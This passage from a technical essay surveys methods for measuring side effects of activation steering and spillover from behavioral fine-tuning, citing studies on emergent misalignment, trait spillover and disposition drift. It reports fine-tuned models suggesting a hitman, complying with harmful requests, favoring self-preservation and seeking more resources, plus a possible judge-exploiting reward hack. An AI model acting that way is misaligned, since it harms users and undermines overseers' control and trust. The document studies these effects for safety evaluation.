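Most methods kept their target effect when the language changed from English, but their side effects grew. DiffMean's target effect was just as strong, but its side effects more than doubled. FLAS was the main exception, losing more than half of its target effect. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. On the larger model, 14 of 15 methods lost more relevance and 10 lost more fluency.

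Knowledge edits often fail in the opposite way. Qin and colleagues found that English edits did not carry over to Chinese. A tester who checked only the target behavior in Korean would conclude that the steering vector had transferred well, so side effects need testing in every language the model will run in.

### Adapting the edit tests

The before-and-after comparison needs little change to work for steering, and KL divergence remains useful as a quick screen. For their default results, Siu and colleagues discard any setting that shifts the next-token distribution on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. The remaining settings still had side effects, because a small average change can add up over a long reply or be concentrated in certain prompts.

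Testers should add two controls that edit tests rarely include. Steering with a random vector shows how much of a change comes from disturbing the activations at all, and reversing the original vector shows whether the change depends on its direction. In SteerScope, some weak vectors slightly improved the smaller model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but the improvement vanished or became a loss when the researchers reversed the vectors. This suggests a link between the concept and the exam rather than a general benefit from small disturbances.

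Activation steering has no good equivalent of neighborhood prompts. Ong and colleagues' results rule out using behaviors with similar steering vectors, which leaves a fixed list of behaviors. Their data help in choosing that list. The affected behavior alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the steered behavior explained only 5% to 15%. Some behaviors, such as taking initiative and giving examples, change under many different vectors, so every list should include them. Every list should also include safety behaviors, with prompts that could elicit them.

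Steering vectors should also be compared at strengths that have equal effects on the target behavior, rather than by a single score at one strength. Suppose vector A halves flattery and lowers deserved praise by 5%, while vector B removes nearly all flattery and lowers deserved praise by 30%. These figures don't show which vector is better, because B might do less damage than A if the developer reduced B's strength until it also halved flattery.

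## Measuring the spillover of behavioral fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on subjects that the training data never mentions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained a security flaw. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The closest equivalent to a neighborhood prompt here would be another coding request, and a tester who tried only those would have found the insecure code but missed the misaligned answers on other subjects.

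### Raising one trait and measuring 24

A tester who doesn't know where a change will appear can rate a fixed list of traits after every training run, much as Ong and colleagues did for steering. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, did this for fine-tuning and three other methods. When raising one trait shifts another, they call the shift spillover. Their procedure has four steps:

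1. Choose 24 traits, such as cooperation, power-seeking, flattery, caring about the user and claiming to be sentient. For each, write 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, with one sample answer that shows the trait strongly and one that shows it weakly.
2. Remove questions that touch several traits.
3. Raise one trait in a model, using a system prompt that asks for it, eight sample answers in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 sample answers, or reinforcement learning that rewards the trait.
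4. Ask the changed model the test questions for all 24 traits. A judge, GPT-5.6-luna, discards replies that reveal nothing about the trait in question and rates the rest from 0 to 100.

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before assistant training), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suits every model. For example, a base model has no system prompt.

For the filter in step 2, the judge scored every sample answer on every trait. If a question's strong and weak answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait, Hunter and colleagues removed the question and had a model rewrite it or write a new one. A question whose answers differed too much on only one unintended trait could still pass.

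To compute spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$, let $M$ be the original model and $M_A$ the model after raising $A$. Then

$$S(A \to B) = z_B(M_A) - z_B(M), \qquad z_B(X) = \frac{1}{\sigma_B}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}, \qquad q_i = \frac{s_i + 0.5}{101}$$

where $s_i$ is the judge's rating of model $X$ on test question $i$. Dividing by $\sigma_B$, the standard deviation of the logarithms across questions and models, puts all traits on a similar scale. The logarithm gives more weight to changes near the ends of the rating scale. Before that division, a rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40, while a rise from 90 to 100 adds 3.15. The shift in the target itself is $S(A \to A)$.

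In the median run, the 23 other traits moved an average of 0.27 times as far as the target. Their shifts add up to about six times the target's, although many of them are correlated. The average ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 across methods and models, and runs that moved the target further also had more spillover. These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so random noise makes spillover look somewhat larger than it is.

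Training failed to raise the target trait in 24 of the 240 runs. Supervised fine-tuning did not make Qwen3.5-9B or Nemotron more agreeable or more caring toward users, perhaps because both already scored high on these traits. The results therefore don't show what else would change if training did raise these traits in those models. In the reinforcement-learning runs, GPT-5.6-luna supplied both the reward and the final ratings, so a model that learned to exploit quirks in its scoring would appear to have acquired the trait.

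### Training that targets no trait

Edit tests compare the edited model with the original. For fine-tuning, this comparison can't separate the effect of the trait in the training data from the effect of any further training. Hunter and colleagues therefore added a control that edit tests lack, fine-tuning three copies of each model on data built like the trait data but meant to teach no particular trait.

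This neutral training still shifted the models. In Qwen3.5-9B, it moved traits about half as much as typical spillover did. A tester who compared the trained models only with the original would have attributed such shifts to whatever trait the training was meant to teach.

Hunter and colleagues also measured drift, the average shift in a trait when the training targets other traits. To use drift as a forecast, they leave out the run they want to predict:

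$$\hat S(A \to B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{A' \ne A,\; A' \ne B} S(A' \to B)$$

This forecast doesn't use information about which trait the developer is training, yet its rank correlation with the measured spillover of supervised fine-tuning was 0.58. Much of the spillover therefore doesn't depend on that trait.

Drift moved Qwen3.5-9B toward its base version. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the original difference between the base model and the assistant. Scores that start near one end of the scale tend to move toward the middle, but the correlation was still 0.72 after allowing for this. One interpretation is that almost any fine-tuning partly undoes the training that gave the assistant its character.

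An earlier version of the experiment also found a common shift in the models' activations. Hunter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base separately on each of 24 traits and recorded how each run shifted the model's activations on neutral prompts. A single shared direction made up about half the length of each shift. No two runs shifted the activations in opposite directions, even when they taught opposite behaviors.

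Drift and neutral training are different baselines. Training on other traits raised Qwen3.5-9B's tendency to claim sentience by 0.72 on average, while neutral training raised it by 0.15. This may be because sample answers that strongly express any trait share features that neutral answers lack, such as firm opinions or frequent use of "I".

Neutral data can also pass on the traits of the model that wrote it. In another early experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers that three other models had written without instructions about traits. Llama's traits moved toward those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for gpt-4.1-mini. For Nemotron, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. The same model should therefore write both the neutral data and the trait data.

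### What remains after subtracting drift

Surprisingly, supervised fine-tuning on cooperation made the models comply more with requests to harm someone and show less care for the user. The table compares these shifts with both baselines. The cooperation figures are averages over the three models, while the baselines are for Qwen3.5-9B alone, so the remainders are rough estimates.

| | Compliance with harmful requests | Caring about the user |
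|---|---|---|
| Shift after training on cooperation | +0.84 | −0.52 |
| Drift | +0.56 | −0.99 |
| Shift minus drift | +0.28 | +0.47 |
| Shift after neutral training | +0.15 | −0.34 |
| Shift minus neutral training | +0.69 | −0.18 |

Only a third of the rise in harmful compliance remains after subtracting drift. The same adjustment changes the effect on caring about the user from negative to positive, because cooperation training lowered this trait by less than training on other traits usually did. The drop is therefore no evidence of a special link between cooperation and indifference to users.

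Subtracting drift probably removes too much, because drift includes some real spillover from the several malevolent traits among the other 23. Training on spitefulness alone raised harmful compliance by about 1.2, and a list with fewer malevolent traits would give a different baseline. Subtracting the neutral shift probably removes too little, because it leaves in the effects of whatever the trait datasets have in common. For harmful compliance, the part of the shift due to cooperation itself plausibly lies between 0.28 and 0.69.

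A developer deciding whether to release the model should still look at the full 0.84, because users would encounter all of it, whatever its cause. The subtraction helps the developer decide what to fix. If most of a shift is drift, removing a few examples from the cooperation data won't help much, and the developer should change the training method instead.

### What predicts spillover

Measuring spillover between every pair of traits takes many training runs, so Hunter and colleagues tested ways to forecast it with less compute. The table gives each forecast's rank correlation with the spillover of supervised fine-tuning, over all pairs of different traits.

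| Forecast based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| the same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| a system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| drift | 0.58 |
| reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions, at best | 0.35 |
| neutral training | 0.34 |
| correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| the model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
| the reversed pair | 0.18 |

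A forecast can score well on these correlations by identifying which traits move easily, even if it has no information about the effect of a particular target. Some of the 0.71 may therefore come from drift that the models share. The models were also trained on the same sample answers, so any quirks in those answers would affect all of them. Subtracting drift from both the forecast and the measured spillover before comparing them would be more informative.

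System prompts are the most practical forecast in the table because they require no training. Sample answers in the prompt worked well for the base model (0.67) but poorly for the assistant version (0.16), so they are a less reliable substitute.

The human forecast is based on the assumption that traits that go together in people also go together in models. Hunter and colleagues matched each trait to a concept from personality research, and Claude Opus 5.5 derived predictions from the known correlations between those concepts. Some predictions were accurate. For example, training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as predicted. But training on narcissism changed honesty and humility by only −0.08, compared with a forecast of −0.60. For cooperation, the predicted changes in harmful compliance, agreeableness and caring about the user had the wrong sign.

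Unlike a correlation between two human traits, spillover between two traits often differs by direction, as side effects do under steering. Spillover in one direction was therefore a poor predictor of spillover in the other. If it had predicted well, a developer could have trained a model to seek power, seen which harmless traits rose with it, and avoided training on those. This approach looks more promising for reinforcement learning, where the correlation between the two directions reached 0.56.

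### Harmless traits that raise harmful ones

Hunter and colleagues looked for harmless training targets that raised malevolent traits in all three models. These were the largest effects of supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the models:

| Trained trait | Trait that rose | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
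| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

The exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain because each combination of trait, method and model had only one training run, and picking the largest of several hundred shifts tends to select overestimates. The three models agree on the direction, which makes it less likely to be due to chance but doesn't rule out a shared cause in the training data.

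The judge seems to be a smaller problem. When Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 1,200 of the replies again, its ratings correlated at 0.92 with the original ones. But two language models may share blind spots, and Hunter and colleagues only spot-checked the ratings against human judgment.

A more basic difficulty is that no natural answer shows just one trait. A sample answer meant to show cooperation may also show deference or compliance. The model might then have learned compliance directly from the examples, even if it has no internal link between cooperation and compliance. The filter reduces this problem but covers only 24 traits. Training on several independently written sets of cooperation answers would show whether the effect comes from the trait or from one set of examples.

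It is also unclear which spillover counts as a fault. Hunter and colleagues treat every shift outside the target as spillover, but they acknowledge that some pairs, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are related in meaning. Similarly, helping with whatever someone asks could be part of cooperation. A model that claims to have feelings might also prefer not to be shut down, which would be consistent with its claim. This would resemble how a false fact implanted by training on documents affects answers to indirect questions.

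A knowledge edit that changes Messi's club should also change his league if the new club plays in a different one. But if a model is fine-tuned to claim sentience, its developer may not want it to seek self-preservation, even if that follows from the claim. A specification for behavior therefore has to state separately whether a change is a consequence of the target and whether it is acceptable, which an edit test treats as the same question.

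### Other studies with a control

Using the same prompts for both training sets gives a stricter control, because only the answers differ. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets, such as insecure code and bad financial advice. They trained a matching control on harmless answers for each run, and for 12 of the datasets the control used the same prompts. They then tested eight behaviors, leaving out test questions from the subject of the training data. If $r$ is how often the original model misbehaves and $r'$ how often the fine-tuned one does, the shift is

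$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

If a model's rate of deceptive answers rises from 60% to 80%, its shift is 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 of the 40 percentage points it could have risen.

The shift averaged 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 in the controls, so nearly all of it came from the harmful answers. This is compatible with the finding that neutral training moves many traits, because Domingues and colleagues let rises and falls cancel out in their average, tested only misbehavior, trained their controls on good answers rather than neutral ones, and used a learning rate one-twentieth as high as the one Hunter and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. Deception fell by 0.114 in the controls, so the effect of harmful training on deception appears larger when measured against the controls (0.543) than against the original models (0.429).

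Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on the secure-code control, while no other control produced a shift above 0.090. Secure code was the only control that used different prompts from its harmful counterpart, so some of the apparent effect of insecure code on this model may come from training on code in general.

The same study shows why a list of behaviors is better than one overall rate. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the longer test.

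A control run should also train for as long as the run it is compared with. When Betley and colleagues trained a Qwen coding model on secure or insecure code, the probability of misaligned choices at first changed quickly in both cases, and the two diverged only after about 40 steps. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how a model picks up a preference, such as a favorite animal, from data written by another model with that preference. Even when the model that wrote the data had no such preference, the trained model's probability of naming a given animal rose, fell or briefly spiked. The probability fluctuated most for animals that the trained model already favored. A researcher who compares runs at only one point in training could mistake one of these spikes for an effect of the data.

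The training method also affects drift. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school math and measured its Dark Triad traits, which include narcissism. Most shifts were within the margin of error until training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. Models trained with a KL penalty for departing from the original model barely drifted at any training length. If a model's spillover is mostly drift, its developer could try such a penalty first.

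Large changes inside a model don't always produce large changes in its behavior. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. They tracked each model's activations along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. In Llama and Qwen, sensible answers moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as dangerous ones did. But across the four models, at most 0.46% of replies were misaligned after training on sensible answers, compared with 7% to 26% after training on dangerous ones. The pattern across all seven directions distinguished the two cases much better than distance alone. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which also includes a secure-code control, found that when models role-played different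 characters, their internal representations varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than on secure code.

Conversely, a model can change internally in ways that don't show in its answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share of harmful answers. The reference was a copy trained only on correct advice. Kaplan also sampled each model twice to measure how much the scores varied by chance, typically about 3 percentage points. The table shows how much less often the model turned down chances to expand its own resources or role than the reference did.

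| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the reference with reasoning on, but gave very different answers with reasoning off. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text seemed to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did, though Kaplan calls this estimate less certain. Part of the effect may therefore come from the presence of a reasoning phase rather than its content.

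Hunter and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off, so their results for that model may overstate the spillover that users would see with reasoning on. A developer who tests only with reasoning on could miss changes that appear when someone turns it off to save money.
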